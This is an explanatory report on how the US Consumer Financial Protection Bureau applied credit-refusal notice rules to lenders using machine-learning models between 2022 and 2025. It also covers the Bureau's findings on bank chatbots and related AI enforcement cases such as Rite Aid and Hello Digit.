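# The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on algorithmic credit and AI chatbots

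## The Bureau, its powers and the law on credit refusals before 2022

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, or the Bureau) is the US federal agency responsible for consumer finance, including mortgages, credit cards, bank accounts and debt collection. From 2022 to January 2025, it applied existing consumer law to lenders that use AI to decide who gets credit and to banks that answer customers through chatbots. It withdrew its guidance on AI lending in May 2025. That guidance was based on a requirement, dating from the 1970s, that lenders tell rejected applicants why they were turned down or how to find out.

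Congress created the Bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, in response to the financial crisis. Until then, seven agencies had shared the authority to write consumer finance rules. That authority passed to the Bureau on July 21, 2011, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). The Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, up to an annual cap, rather than from Congress's yearly spending bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026).

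The Bureau has authority over companies that take deposits, make or service loans, collect debts or gather data for credit reports, according to an overview by the Congressional Research Service. It generally has no authority over car dealers, real estate agents or shops selling nonfinancial goods, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Introduction to Financial Services* (2021).

### What the Bureau can do, and with what force

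The Bureau has four main tools, which differ a good deal in force. It can write binding rules under 19 federal laws, most of them older than the Bureau itself. It generally has to publish a draft and take comments first, and it can then act against a company that breaks the finished rule. The Bureau also issues guidance, such as bulletins and circulars, to explain how it reads the law or what its examiners will look for. Guidance is not binding, as the Bureau spelled out in January 2021, in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Issues Final Rule*, when it adopted a formal rule on the limits of its own supervisory guidance. An agency that takes a lender to court therefore has to prove that the lender broke a statute or a rule, not just that it ignored guidance. Likewise, withdrawing guidance does not change the underlying duty.

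The official interpretations that the Bureau publishes alongside some of its rules fall in between. A lender that follows them in good faith is protected from civil liability. The Federal Reserve's copy of the *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* opens with a statement of this protection. The interpretations contain most of the practical detail on how to explain a refusal, so they are important to the rest of this report.

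The Bureau's other two tools, supervision and enforcement, apply to individual companies. In supervision, the Bureau confidentially sends in examiners and demands reports. An examiner's criticism is not a legal judgment, but a company that ignores it risks enforcement, in which the Bureau brings a public case against the company for breaking the law.

### Two duties in one statute

The AI guidance centers on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). As Congress passed it in 1974, the act banned credit discrimination only on the basis of sex or marital status. Amendments of March 1976 added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. They also required creditors to give reasons for refusing credit. Both changes are in the U.S. Code under *Scope of prohibition*, and both took effect a year after the amendments passed.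 Regulation B is the binding rule that fills in the details. The Bureau took it over from the Federal Reserve and reissued it in December 2011. Dodd-Frank also gave the Bureau enforcement authority over nonbank lenders and an office devoted to fair lending, as the CFPB explained at the time. A car dealer exempt from the Bureau's version of the rule still has to obey ECOA.

The two duties are separate. A lender that discriminates against nobody still breaks the law if it refuses someone without proper reasons, and an honest statement of reasons does not excuse discrimination. (Until 2026 Regulation B also recognized disparate impact, meaning liability for a neutral practice with unjustified unequal effects.)

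*Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB's first circular on AI lending, sets out several reasons why Congress required lenders to explain credit refusals. The first was to deter discrimination, since a lender that must explain a refusal has less room to refuse for a forbidden reason. The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments called the notice "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban on discrimination. The second was to educate applicants, who can work on the problem once they know why they were refused. The committee also wanted applicants to be able to correct mistakes, because a lender may have acted on wrong or incomplete information, and it expected some benefit to competition among lenders. All of these purposes depend on the stated reason being the true one, because a plausible but wrong reason doesn't deter discrimination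 and leads the applicant to fix the wrong thing.

### What a refusal notice must contain

The legal term for the trigger is "adverse action", which covers more than a rejected loan application. *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, in *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, gives Regulation B's definition: refusing credit on substantially the terms requested (unless the applicant accepts a counteroffer), closing an account or worsening its terms, or refusing a request for a higher limit. The definition excludes changes that affect substantially all of a class of accounts and actions taken because of a current default.

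Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. It also has 30 days to give notice after taking adverse action on an existing account or an incomplete application, though it can instead ask for whatever an incomplete application is missing. If it makes a counteroffer that the applicant does not take up, it has 90 days. For consumers, the notice must normally be in writing, and it must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. An applicant who asks within 60 days must get the reasons within 30 days of the request.

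The reasons a lender gives must be specific. It cannot say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the passing score. It must name every principal reason, though according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this part of the rule, listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence." It may even have to list "age of automobile" when the applicant can see no connection between a car's age and repaying a loan.

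Applicants often receive a second list of factors along with the reasons for a refusal, and lenders have confused the two. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs credit reports and scores, requires a lender that used a credit score in a refusal to disclose the score. The lender must also disclose up to four "key factors" that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score but may have little to do with the decision. For example, high card balances might have lowered an applicant's score, while the lender refused her because her income was too low for the loan. If she relied on the key factors, she would pay down her cards and be refused again for the same reason. The two lists sometimes coincide, but the official interpretation states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA. *Consumer Compliance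 Outlook* points out that a general reference to the key factors is not an adequate reason either.

### Scorecards and machine-learning models

Lenders could manage all this with the scoring systems they had when the rules took shape. A scorecard gives the applicant a set number of points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a passing mark, so anyone holding the card can see where the applicant lost points. The official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and then name the factors with the biggest gaps. Suppose someone gets 55 points for payment record, 20 for existing debt and 30 for length of residence, while people who barely pass average 60, 45 and 35. The gaps are 5, 25 and 5, so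 existing debt is the main reason. If the averages for all applicants are 90, 50 and 38, the gaps become 35, 30 and 8, and payment record becomes the main reason. Both answers comply, so the law allowed some variation in which reason came first, as long as the system had actually scored that factor.

A machine-learning model has no such scorecard. It learns from past loans which patterns go with repayment, and those patterns can involve many variables at once. A recent change of job might not affect one applicant's score but sharply lower that of another who has also just opened three credit cards. There may be no single number of points that the second applicant lost for the job change, because the combination lowered the score. The scale also differs. Upstart (2020) told the Bureau that its lending model used more than 800 variables and had trained on more than nine million repayment events.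 In its earlier announcement of its first regulatory letter, Upstart had granted that scorecards were "simple and intuitive" but argued that they measured risk poorly.

Lenders with such models usually rely on post-hoc explanation, a second calculation made after the decision to estimate how much each input contributed. Because the result is an estimate of the model's reasons, the lender needs some way of knowing that it is right.

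### The encouraging years

At first the Bureau was more interested in what the new models could do for people whom scorecards shut out, and it does not seem to have been alarmed by any of this. It estimated that 26 million Americans had no record at the national credit bureaus, and that another 19 million had records too thin or too old to produce a widely used credit score. In February 2017 it opened an inquiry into "alternative data", such as rent and phone payments, that might show whether these people were likely to repay a loan.

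Upstart ran an online lending platform that considered applicants' education and employment history as well as their credit scores, and it wanted to know whether the Bureau would take action against it. On September 14, 2017, the CFPB (2017) sent Upstart a no-action letter, the first the agency had issued. In the letter, which applied for three years, staff said they had "no present intention" of recommending action under ECOA over Upstart's underwriting model. In exchange, Upstart would report regularly on its lending. An appendix stated that the letter was not a safe harbor or an interpretation of the law, and staff could revoke it at any time. The CFPB also stressed in its announcement that it was not endorsing any variable or modeling technique.

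In August 2019 the CFPB published *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. It reported Upstart's comparison of its own model with a hypothetical traditional one, run on Upstart's pool of applicants. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, at average interest rates 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested, and the company's fair lending tests found no disparities that called for further analysis under its compliance plan. The Bureau did not replicate these results. The figures don't separate the effect of machine learning from that of the extra data, but they are decent evidence that the two together can widen access to credit. The comparison did not test whether refused applicants got accurate reasons.

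The Bureau took up that second matter on July 7, 2020, in *Innovation spotlight*, a blog post by three of its officials, Patrice Alexander Ficklin, Tom Pahl and Paul Watkins. They worried that legal uncertainty was slowing the adoption of AI in lending, but wrote that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility". A lender does not have to explain how a factor hurts an applicant, which helps when a model relies on a connection that nobody would guess. It also does not have to choose from a fixed list of reasons, so it can describe unusual data in its own words. The officials invited companies to try out new kinds of notice under Bureau programs that offered a legal safe harbor.

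The flexibility helped only lenders that already knew the main reasons for their models' decisions, and the three officials more or less conceded this. The open questions they listed included how accurate explanation methods are for complex models and how to pick principal reasons when the official examples dated from 1982. The Bureau later placed a warning above the post, calling it an "incomplete description" of the law.

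On November 30, 2020, the Bureau renewed Upstart's protection for another 36 months, announcing a letter "to Facilitate the Use of Artificial Intelligence". The conditions were tougher this time. Consumer Finance Monitor reported in *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020) that the company had to test its model regularly for adverse impact on different groups, look for less discriminatory alternatives, give the Bureau access to the code behind this testing plan and warn it before making significant changes. According to Orrick's *CFPB issues automated underwriting NAL to Fintech* (2020), the protection covered claims of discrimination and the Bureau's power over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. The duty to give reasons for refusing credit was not on the list, so Upstart had no special treatment there.

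On March 29, 2021, the Bureau joined the Federal Reserve and three other regulators of banks and credit unions in asking the public how financial institutions use AI. The FDIC's copy of the *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* contains 17 questions. One covers how common post-hoc methods are and where they fall short. Question 15 is about how a lender using AI can identify its reasons for refusing credit, and whether Regulation B is clear enough about this. The agencies listed the 2020 blog post among the documents that might be relevant, so it was still the Bureau's fullest public statement on the subject.

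On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the Bureau that it planned to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The Bureau wanted time to review them, but Upstart did not want to wait and asked to shorten the term of its no-action letter. It cited a "rapid pace of change in credit markets," as quoted in Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022). The Bureau treated this as a request to terminate the letter and did so on June 8. Its tone had changed since 2017, when it wrote that the letter was not a safe harbor. In its 2022 announcement, it described the arrangement as "immunizing the lender" from fair lending charges. The termination order also addressed the risk that the public had taken the letter for a seal of approval, as Consumer Finance Monitor reported in *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). Nearly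 five years after first issuing Upstart a no-action letter, the Bureau had "not performed the analysis necessary" to say whether the company's model complied with ECOA.

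## What the 2022 and 2023 circulars required of lenders using AI

On May 26, 2022, thirteen days before it ended Upstart's special treatment, the Bureau published *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, about lenders whose models are so complex that nobody can tell why a particular applicant was rejected. The Bureau addresses its circulars to everyone who enforces consumer finance law, including state attorneys general and bank regulators, hoping they will apply the law consistently.

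The circular, written as a question and answer, states that lenders must still give specific reasons for refusing credit when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately.

ECOA requires a lender's notice to give specific reasons, Regulation B requires it to give the principal reasons, and the official interpretations require those reasons to be accurate. None of these texts exempts any technology, and a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defense. The Bureau therefore concluded that a lender may not use a model if it cannot determine the reasons for the model's decisions, because it could not write a lawful notice.

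Most of this is quotation, but the conclusion mattered a great deal to lenders because it meant that a rule about letters also limited which models they could use. ECOA doesn't list permitted algorithms, but a lender doesn't know in advance whom its model will reject, so it can't safely use a model whose rejections it can't explain. Telling applicants only that they have a right to ask for reasons doesn't solve the problem, because some of them will ask.

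The lender has to explain fairly little, though. The Bureau repeated in an endnote that a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The lender must still have a reliable ranking of the factors that hurt that application most.

With a black-box model, that ranking usually comes from a post-hoc explanation. The Bureau covered these explanations in a single sentence, in the circular's first endnote. It wrote that they "approximate models", that lenders must still be able to validate the accuracy of the approximations, and that this may not be possible with less interpretable models.

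The Bureau did not explain how lenders should do this validation. FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests financial technology, noted in *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) that the circular did not discuss particular techniques, validation methods or accuracy thresholds. The endnote also cites no legal text. Strictly speaking, Regulation B penalizes lenders for giving wrong reasons, not for failing to test their tools, so a lender that never checked its tool but happened to give the right reasons would have complied, though it could not have known that it had.

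### The closest box on the form

Regulation B includes sample notices that lenders can copy. One lists 23 reasons for refusing credit plus an open-ended entry, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A lender whose model was trained on unusual data may find that none of the 23 reasons fits.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), issued on September 19, the Bureau said that a lender may not tick the closest reason on the form's list if the model relied on something else. The lender must change the form, or tick "other" and write in the real reason, even if that reason will surprise the applicant. A comment in the appendix to Regulation B had already prohibited ticking the closest reason, in almost the same words.

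The Bureau then turned from the accuracy of a lender's stated reasons to their specificity, where it had less existing text to rely on. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, the lender might think of this as a matter of future earnings and write "insufficient projected income". The Bureau thought that giving this reason would probably break the law. The applicant might look for extra income, even though she was rejected because of her profession.

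Its other main example concerned existing customers. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where he shops or what he buys, "purchasing history" or "disfavored business patronage" would probably not be enough. The lender would likely have to give details such as the type of establishment, its location or the kind of goods. This had some basis in real life. The Bureau cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit lines based partly on purchases at places like pawn shops and nightclubs. (The Bureau added that using such data might also be illegal discrimination, which an honest notice would not cure.)

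The argument for requiring detail is sensible. A lender need not explain how a factor relates to repayment, so the applicant learns only the factor's name. If that name is vague, she can't tell what to check or change.

But lenders also have good reasons to use broader labels. Two months earlier, FinRegLab had noted that many lenders group related inputs under one "reason code", which is especially useful for machine-learning models. When a model has several hundred inputs, each may contribute very little, so a list of the top four could leave out most of what led to the decision. Combining payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late into "delinquency" omits little that an applicant needs, but combining pawn shops and nightclubs into "purchasing history" hides which purchases counted against them. The Bureau gave examples of labels that were too broad but no general test for identifying them.

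### Which reason comes first

Even on a traditional scorecard, the main reason for a refusal can depend on whether the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed or with everyone who applied. The CFPB's official interpretations accept both comparisons, as well as any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either one. A lender using a machine-learning model has to use one of these other methods, because its model does not assign points to each factor.

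The usual substitute is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the factors. The lender starts with the record of a reference applicant who passed and switches one factor at a time to the rejected applicant's value, noting how much the score falls at each step. Each fall can depend on which factors the lender has already switched, so it repeats the process in every possible order and averages the falls for each factor. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a version of this for refusal notices in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022).

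The contributions always add up to the full difference between the two scores. This is presumably why Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) argues, contrary to the Bureau's endnote, that Shapley-based methods are not based on approximations of the model. Zest AI sells such tools, but its argument has merit. Some explanation methods build a simpler imitation of the model and explain that instead, whereas the Shapley calculation uses the model's own outputs (although lenders often have to estimate it when there are many factors). Even though the contributions add up exactly, the biggest one may not belong to the most important reason.

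Suppose high utilization (using up most of a credit limit) and a short credit history would each lower an applicant's score by 10 points on their own, but by 50 together. If the lender switches utilization first, it accounts for 10 points and credit history for the other 40. Reversing the order swaps the numbers. Each factor's Shapley value is the average, 25 points, and the two add up to 50. But if the applicant fixed either problem, only the other's 10-point reduction would remain, so she would regain 40 points, much more than the 25 attributed to that problem.

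This can change what goes in the notice. Suppose the applicant has a third weakness, recent inquiries, that lowers her score by 30 points regardless of the other two. It has the highest Shapley value, so the lender lists it first. But if she missed the cutoff by 35 points, fixing the inquiries would leave her 5 points short, while fixing either of the other weaknesses would get her the loan.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) works through a similar case using the Wells Fargo method. The notice in that case has room for two reasons and leaves out both interacting factors. If the utilization figure in the applicant's credit report were wrong, the notice would not prompt her to check it, which defeats one of the purposes of requiring reasons.

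Shanklin and colleagues show that ranking factors by how many points each repair would restore doesn't always work either. Some models might apply a penalty if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing one restores nothing, so each would look harmless and the notice might mention neither. How lenders should rank factors depends on whether a "principal reason" is the factor that contributed most to the decision or the one most worth fixing, and Regulation B doesn't settle this. Computer scientists define a counterfactual explanation more precisely, as one that identifies a change sufficient to reverse a decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) attributes the comparative vagueness of principal reasons to their origin in law.

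The Bureau did not discuss interactions between variables in either circular. Lenders could disclose the combination itself, but this has its own risks. FinRegLab gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments count much more heavily against an applicant when the mortgage is large. An applicant who learned that this combination led to her denial might rush to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on her other debts.

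### Tests of explanation tools

Whether lenders can validate these tools at all is partly an empirical question. FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford made the first serious public attempt to answer it. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested tools from seven companies and several open-source tools on the same four credit models. These ranged from a logistic regression, the traditional kind of credit model, to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The data came from a credit bureau and covered a representative sample of US consumers from 2009 to 2017.

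Nobody knew the true reasons for each rejection, so the researchers tested the tools indirectly. They took the inputs that a tool had identified as the reasons for a rejection, changed them in the applicant's favor and checked how far the predicted risk of default fell. Then they did the same with randomly chosen inputs, and with inputs closely correlated with those the tool had identified. If a tool has found the real reasons, changing the inputs it identified should lower the predicted risk the most.

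Some tools passed this test, even on the complex models. Others did no better than a random choice of inputs, a serious failing for a product meant to help lenders explain loan denials. The gap between good and bad tools was wider on complex models. Many tools based on a popular form of Shapley values did well but some did not, and FinRegLab suggested that differences in implementation and sampling were responsible.

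The better tools also tended to agree with one another, especially once the researchers grouped related inputs together. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a finished notice would be accurate. The credit bureau had masked the descriptions of some inputs, so Blattner and colleagues could not test how accurately model inputs would be translated into the reasons applicants read. They could also compare the tools only with each other and with their benchmarks, and a tool that does better than random picks might still miss the most important factor.

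Researchers can check a model's reasons for rejecting applicants against known correct answers by simulating the applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, generated five sets of 300,000 credit records using their own risk formula. They trained a machine-learning model on part of each set, set a cutoff that rejected the riskiest 20%, and calculated Shapley values for 400 rejected applicants per set. They then compared the main reason for each rejection according to the trained model with the main reason according to the true formula. The two matched for 93.2% of applicants.

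The choice of comparison group made a much bigger difference. Sudjianto and Burakov first compared each rejected applicant with 50 randomly chosen people who had barely passed. They then used the 50 people who had barely passed and whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant. This switch changed the main reason for rejection for 32% of rejected applicants, though the model and everyone's records stayed the same.

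One of these applicants had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her credit limit. The randomly chosen group also used an average of 53% of their limits but had fewer late payments, so her late payments ranked as the main reason. Everyone in the similar group had paid late at some point, but they used an average of only 27% of their limits, so her card debt ranked first. The researchers picked her as an extreme case, and all the records are artificial, so the 32% may not carry over to real lenders. But both groups are people who narrowly passed, which is the first comparison the official interpretations suggest. If two reasonable versions of that comparison disagree this often, "substantially similar" does little to constrain lenders, and a lender could validate its tool in good faith and still have a lot of influence over which reasons applicants are given.

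Shanklin and colleagues would narrow that freedom somewhat, arguing for a reference close to the cutoff because the applicant wants to know where she fell short of approval rather than how she differs from an excellent borrower. The Wells Fargo method permits such a reference, but its illustration uses a much stronger profile, with each factor set at a favorable 75th percentile.

### Objections to the circulars

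Lenders had grounds to complain about the procedure, since the Bureau issued the circulars without the public comment that a binding rule normally requires. The CFPB answered in the 2023 circular that circulars are general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. That is correct, but the Bureau also wrote that it was instructing its own staff to follow the circular and advising other enforcers how to read the law, so a bank that expects scrutiny from any of them has good reason to treat the advice as a rule.

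The circulars contained little new law. The requirement to disclose the factors "actually considered or scored", the ban on simply choosing the closest reason on a checklist, and the requirement to disclose even reasons that might surprise an applicant all came from Regulation B's appendix or its official interpretations, which *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* traces back to 1985. Because the duty to give accurate reasons came from these older texts, it survived the Bureau's withdrawal of both circulars in 2025. The circulars' endnote on validation and examples about shopping are harder to find in the older texts.

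Those shopping examples prompt a second complaint, that the Bureau was asking for more detail than its own form does. Under Regulation B's appendix, "proper use" of the main sample forms satisfies the duty to give reasons, according to a copy that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023) presents the 2023 circular as a demand for extra detail, while Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFPB Issues Circular Regarding Artificial Intelligence and Credit Decisions* describes its scope as relatively narrow.

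The word "proper" rules out ticking a false reason. It is less useful against a lender whose reason is true but broad. If "length of residence" is specific enough, it is unclear why "purchasing history" is not. The Bureau's best precedent was an old example in the appendix, under which a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". By the same logic, a lender that penalizes only certain kinds of purchases should name them. That seems a fair extension of the example, but the Bureau itself wrote only that broader wording would "likely" fall short.

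The most serious objection is that the circulars discouraged models that could have helped people get credit. Blattner and colleagues reported that many lenders had held back from machine learning, or used it in ways that limited its value, because they were unsure whether they could trust the models and comply with the rules. If Upstart's figures from 2019 are roughly typical, this caution led lenders to reject some applicants whom a better model would have approved.

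The circulars aren't solely to blame for this, since a lender that gave inaccurate reasons was already breaking the law before 2022. The tests also suggest that complexity alone doesn't rule out a model, because the best tools handled the most complex models in the study. But in the endnote, the Bureau warned lenders that validation might be impossible for some models, and it didn't say which ones or what would count as success. This mostly gave cautious lenders a reason to stick with their scorecards. FinRegLab suggested that regulators could start by defining the qualities of a trustworthy explanation tool, which would have given those lenders something to test against.

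## Chatbots, examinations and joint federal enforcement, 2022 to January 2025

The circulars covered credit decisions, but people mostly contact their bank for routine reasons, such as checking a balance or querying a fee. By 2023, software was handling many of these conversations. On June 6 of that year, the CFPB published *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a report on how financial companies used chatbots and what went wrong for customers.

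All ten of the largest US commercial banks used them. Bank of America's chatbot, Erica, had logged more than a billion interactions with nearly 32 million customers by October 2022. The Bureau put the number of people who used a bank's chatbot that year at over 98 million, or about 37% of the US population. (The percentage looks wrong. It fits the adult population, but 98 million is closer to 30% of everyone in the country.)

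Many of these chatbots were fairly simple. A rule-based chatbot follows a decision tree or looks for keywords, then gives a prewritten reply. It can handle only the requests its designers planned for, so it is more likely to leave customers stuck. A chatbot built on a large language model composes its reply by predicting what text should come next, using patterns from its training data. It can handle far more ways of asking a question, but it is more likely to mislead customers because its answers can be false even when they are fluent. Banks were starting to move to language models when the Bureau wrote its report.

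### What went wrong for customers

A rule-based chatbot may not recognize that a customer is disputing a payment unless she uses the right words. Even if it does, it may only be able to repeat the account record she says is wrong.

Customers also described what the Bureau called "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats the same replies and offers no way to reach a person. In July 2022, a credit card customer whose payment was due that day complained that a virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles". The customer could not reach anyone to take the payment and expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. Another person tried to tell a debt collector that they owed it nothing, but the chat feature kept prompting them to log in to an account they did not have.

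Chat logs are also a risk because customers type personal details into them. The Bureau's main example was a 2018 attack outside banking, in which hackers tampered with the code of a chatbot on Ticketmaster UK's payments page. The attack affected 9.4 million people and 60,000 payment cards.

In a January 2023 complaint, a customer reported that a bank's chat service had said it would open a dispute and credit the account within 48 hours. The following Tuesday there was no credit, and the dispute did not appear online. A second chat agent confirmed that the first had never opened it, then made the same promise but could not provide a case number. After another 48 hours there was still no dispute, and the customer was chatting with a third agent.

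### When a chatbot's mistake breaks the law

The Bureau warned that a chatbot might fail to recognize that a customer was invoking a federal right. Under the rules on electronic payments, that failure could be expensive for a bank. Benton (2025) explains in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* that a bank must start investigating promptly once a customer gives notice of an error, such as a payment she did not authorize. The notice can be oral or written, and none of the following conditions requires particular words. It must reach the bank within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the error, identify the account and indicate why the customer thinks there is an error.

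Suppose a bank customer types "I never made this $200 payment" into a chatbot that recognizes a dispute only if she uses the word "dispute", and it replies with a list of her recent transactions. She has probably given notice, so the bank generally has 10 business days to finish investigating, or usually up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits her account in the meantime. But if her message never reaches anyone who can investigate, the bank will miss both deadlines. By law, the bank would also have to prove that she authorized the payment.

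If the January 2023 complaint involved this kind of payment, the bank's time limit may have started with the first chat, in which case a week of it had already passed. For credit cards, however, the CFPB's Regulation Z requires customers to give notice in writing, so telling a voice bot about a billing error would not be enough.

In October 2023, the Bureau drew attention to another duty that a bad chatbot might breach. Since 2011, banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets have had to answer customers' requests for information about their own accounts "in a timely manner", but the Bureau had never enforced this provision. The CFPB's advisory opinion *Consumer Information Requests to Large Banks and Credit Unions* (2023) argued that a bank breaks the law if it sets conditions that unreasonably impede such requests. It cited the Bureau's chatbot report as evidence that customers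 struggled to get clear answers. Lawyers writing in Financial Services Perspectives (2024) took the opinion as a warning about ineffective chatbots. Among other exceptions, a bank doesn't have to disclose an algorithm used to calculate credit scores, so a rejected applicant could not use the provision to learn how the model worked.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) lists the opinion as withdrawn in May 2025, but the duty to answer comes from the statute.

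### How good the evidence was

The Bureau quoted eight complaints filed between June 2020 and January 2023. It did not say how it had chosen them, how many others it had received about chatbots or how many chats had gone well, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the report. It also did not compare chatbots with call centers, where staff lose track of disputes too. The January 2023 complaint may itself describe a human failure, because the customer's "chat agents" could have been people.

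Much of the Bureau's market data was secondhand. The 98 million figure came from an article about Erica. The Bureau wrote that chatbots "deliver $8 billion per annum in cost savings", but its source was a 2017 forecast of what they would save by 2022. A *Forbes* article about customer service during the holidays was its source for the survey finding that 80% of people who used a chatbot came away more frustrated.

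The evidence on language models was weaker still. The Bureau relied on tests of general-purpose systems, such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard in early 2023, and on a study of chatbots in medicine. None of these tests covered a bank's own chatbot. The systems tested are now several generations old, so their mistakes are a poor guide to how often a bank's chatbot misleads customers in 2026. The report's figure of 110.9 million bank chatbot users by 2026 is a forecast from 2022, not a count of current users.

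The complaints don't show whether these failures are common, but banks can use them as a list of things to check. A single customer stuck in a loop is enough to show that a chatbot lacks an exit, and a bank can test whether its chatbot forwards disputes worded in unusual ways.

Banks have a reasonable case for using chatbots, which answer immediately at any hour. The 2017 forecast estimated that they would save about $0.70 per conversation. Sweet (2023) noted in *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog* that they may spare customers minutes or hours on hold for a routine question. If chatbots handle address changes and balance requests, staff should have more time for disputes.

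That works only if the bank keeps enough staff, and the Bureau doubted that competition would make it. People usually discover how bad a company's customer service is after they have signed up, when switching is a nuisance. They have even less choice over who services their mortgage or compiles their credit report. The Bureau did not measure this effect, but the incentive it described is real even if the chatbot's answers are accurate.

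The report created no new duties for banks. The Bureau wrote in a footnote that it did not intend the report to impose obligations or interpret any law, so the report carried less weight than even a circular.

On August 12, 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches New Effort to Crack Down on Everyday Headaches* (2024) announced that the Bureau would start work on a rule letting customers reach a human by pressing a single button. The Bureau also planned rules or guidance on when chatbots are unlawful, including cases where customers think they are talking to a person. It does not appear to have followed through on these plans. Its agenda released in July 2026 has 20 active rulemaking projects and five long-term ones, and none of those listed in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2026) is about chatbots or customer service.

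### Four agencies and one FTC case

On April 25, 2023, the Bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, and the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. They pledged to enforce existing law whether or not a violation involved AI. They added in a closing note that the statement had no direct legal effect.

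The four agencies had different jurisdictions, with some overlap. The EEOC can act against an employer whose software screens out job applicants because of a disability. The Justice Department can act against discrimination in housing, lending, education and voting, and it had recently told a court that the Fair Housing Act applies to algorithms that screen tenants. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy. The Bureau was limited to consumer finance, but it interpreted its authority there broadly. According to its announcement of the joint statement, it had advised in August 2022 that digital marketers could be liable when their algorithms choose whom to target with financial products.

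The FTC's December 2023 case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid shows what a public AI case could look like. Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow, search or publicly accuse innocent customers. False matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or asked its suppliers whether they had.

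The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. Murphy's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years* reports that the company disagreed with the allegations but was pleased to settle.

The FTC treated the failure to test an AI system as part of an unlawful practice and named the company. The Bureau later found a similar failure at auto lenders that used AI to explain refusals, but it did so in confidential examinations and did not name the lenders. In such examinations, examiners can ask for a model and fix a problem before it harms many people, but other lenders and rejected applicants learn very little about what happened.

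### Hello Digit and home valuations

The Bureau publicly penalized one company over an algorithm, though not for refusing credit. Hello Digit charged $5 a month for an app that analyzed customers' checking accounts and automatically moved money into savings. It promised that the app "never transfers more than you can afford" and that it would reimburse customers if a transfer caused an overdraft. The CFPB found that the transfers routinely caused overdrafts and that the company often refused to pay. Hello Digit had received nearly 70,000 reimbursement requests since 2017. It also kept interest it had told customers it would not keep.

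The CFPB's order against Hello Digit is dated August 10, 2022 (*Hello Digit, LLC*, 2022). The company had to pay a $2.7 million penalty and the reimbursements it had wrongly denied, which came to at least $68,145 according to JD Supra's *CFPB Announces $2.7 Million Fine*. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The legal violation was deception. The Bureau could hold Hello Digit to its own guarantee of no overdrafts, so it did not have to decide how accurate a savings algorithm should be. The case is a useful warning about advertising, but it offers little guidance on a lender that makes no promises about its model and gives applicants the wrong reasons for a refusal.

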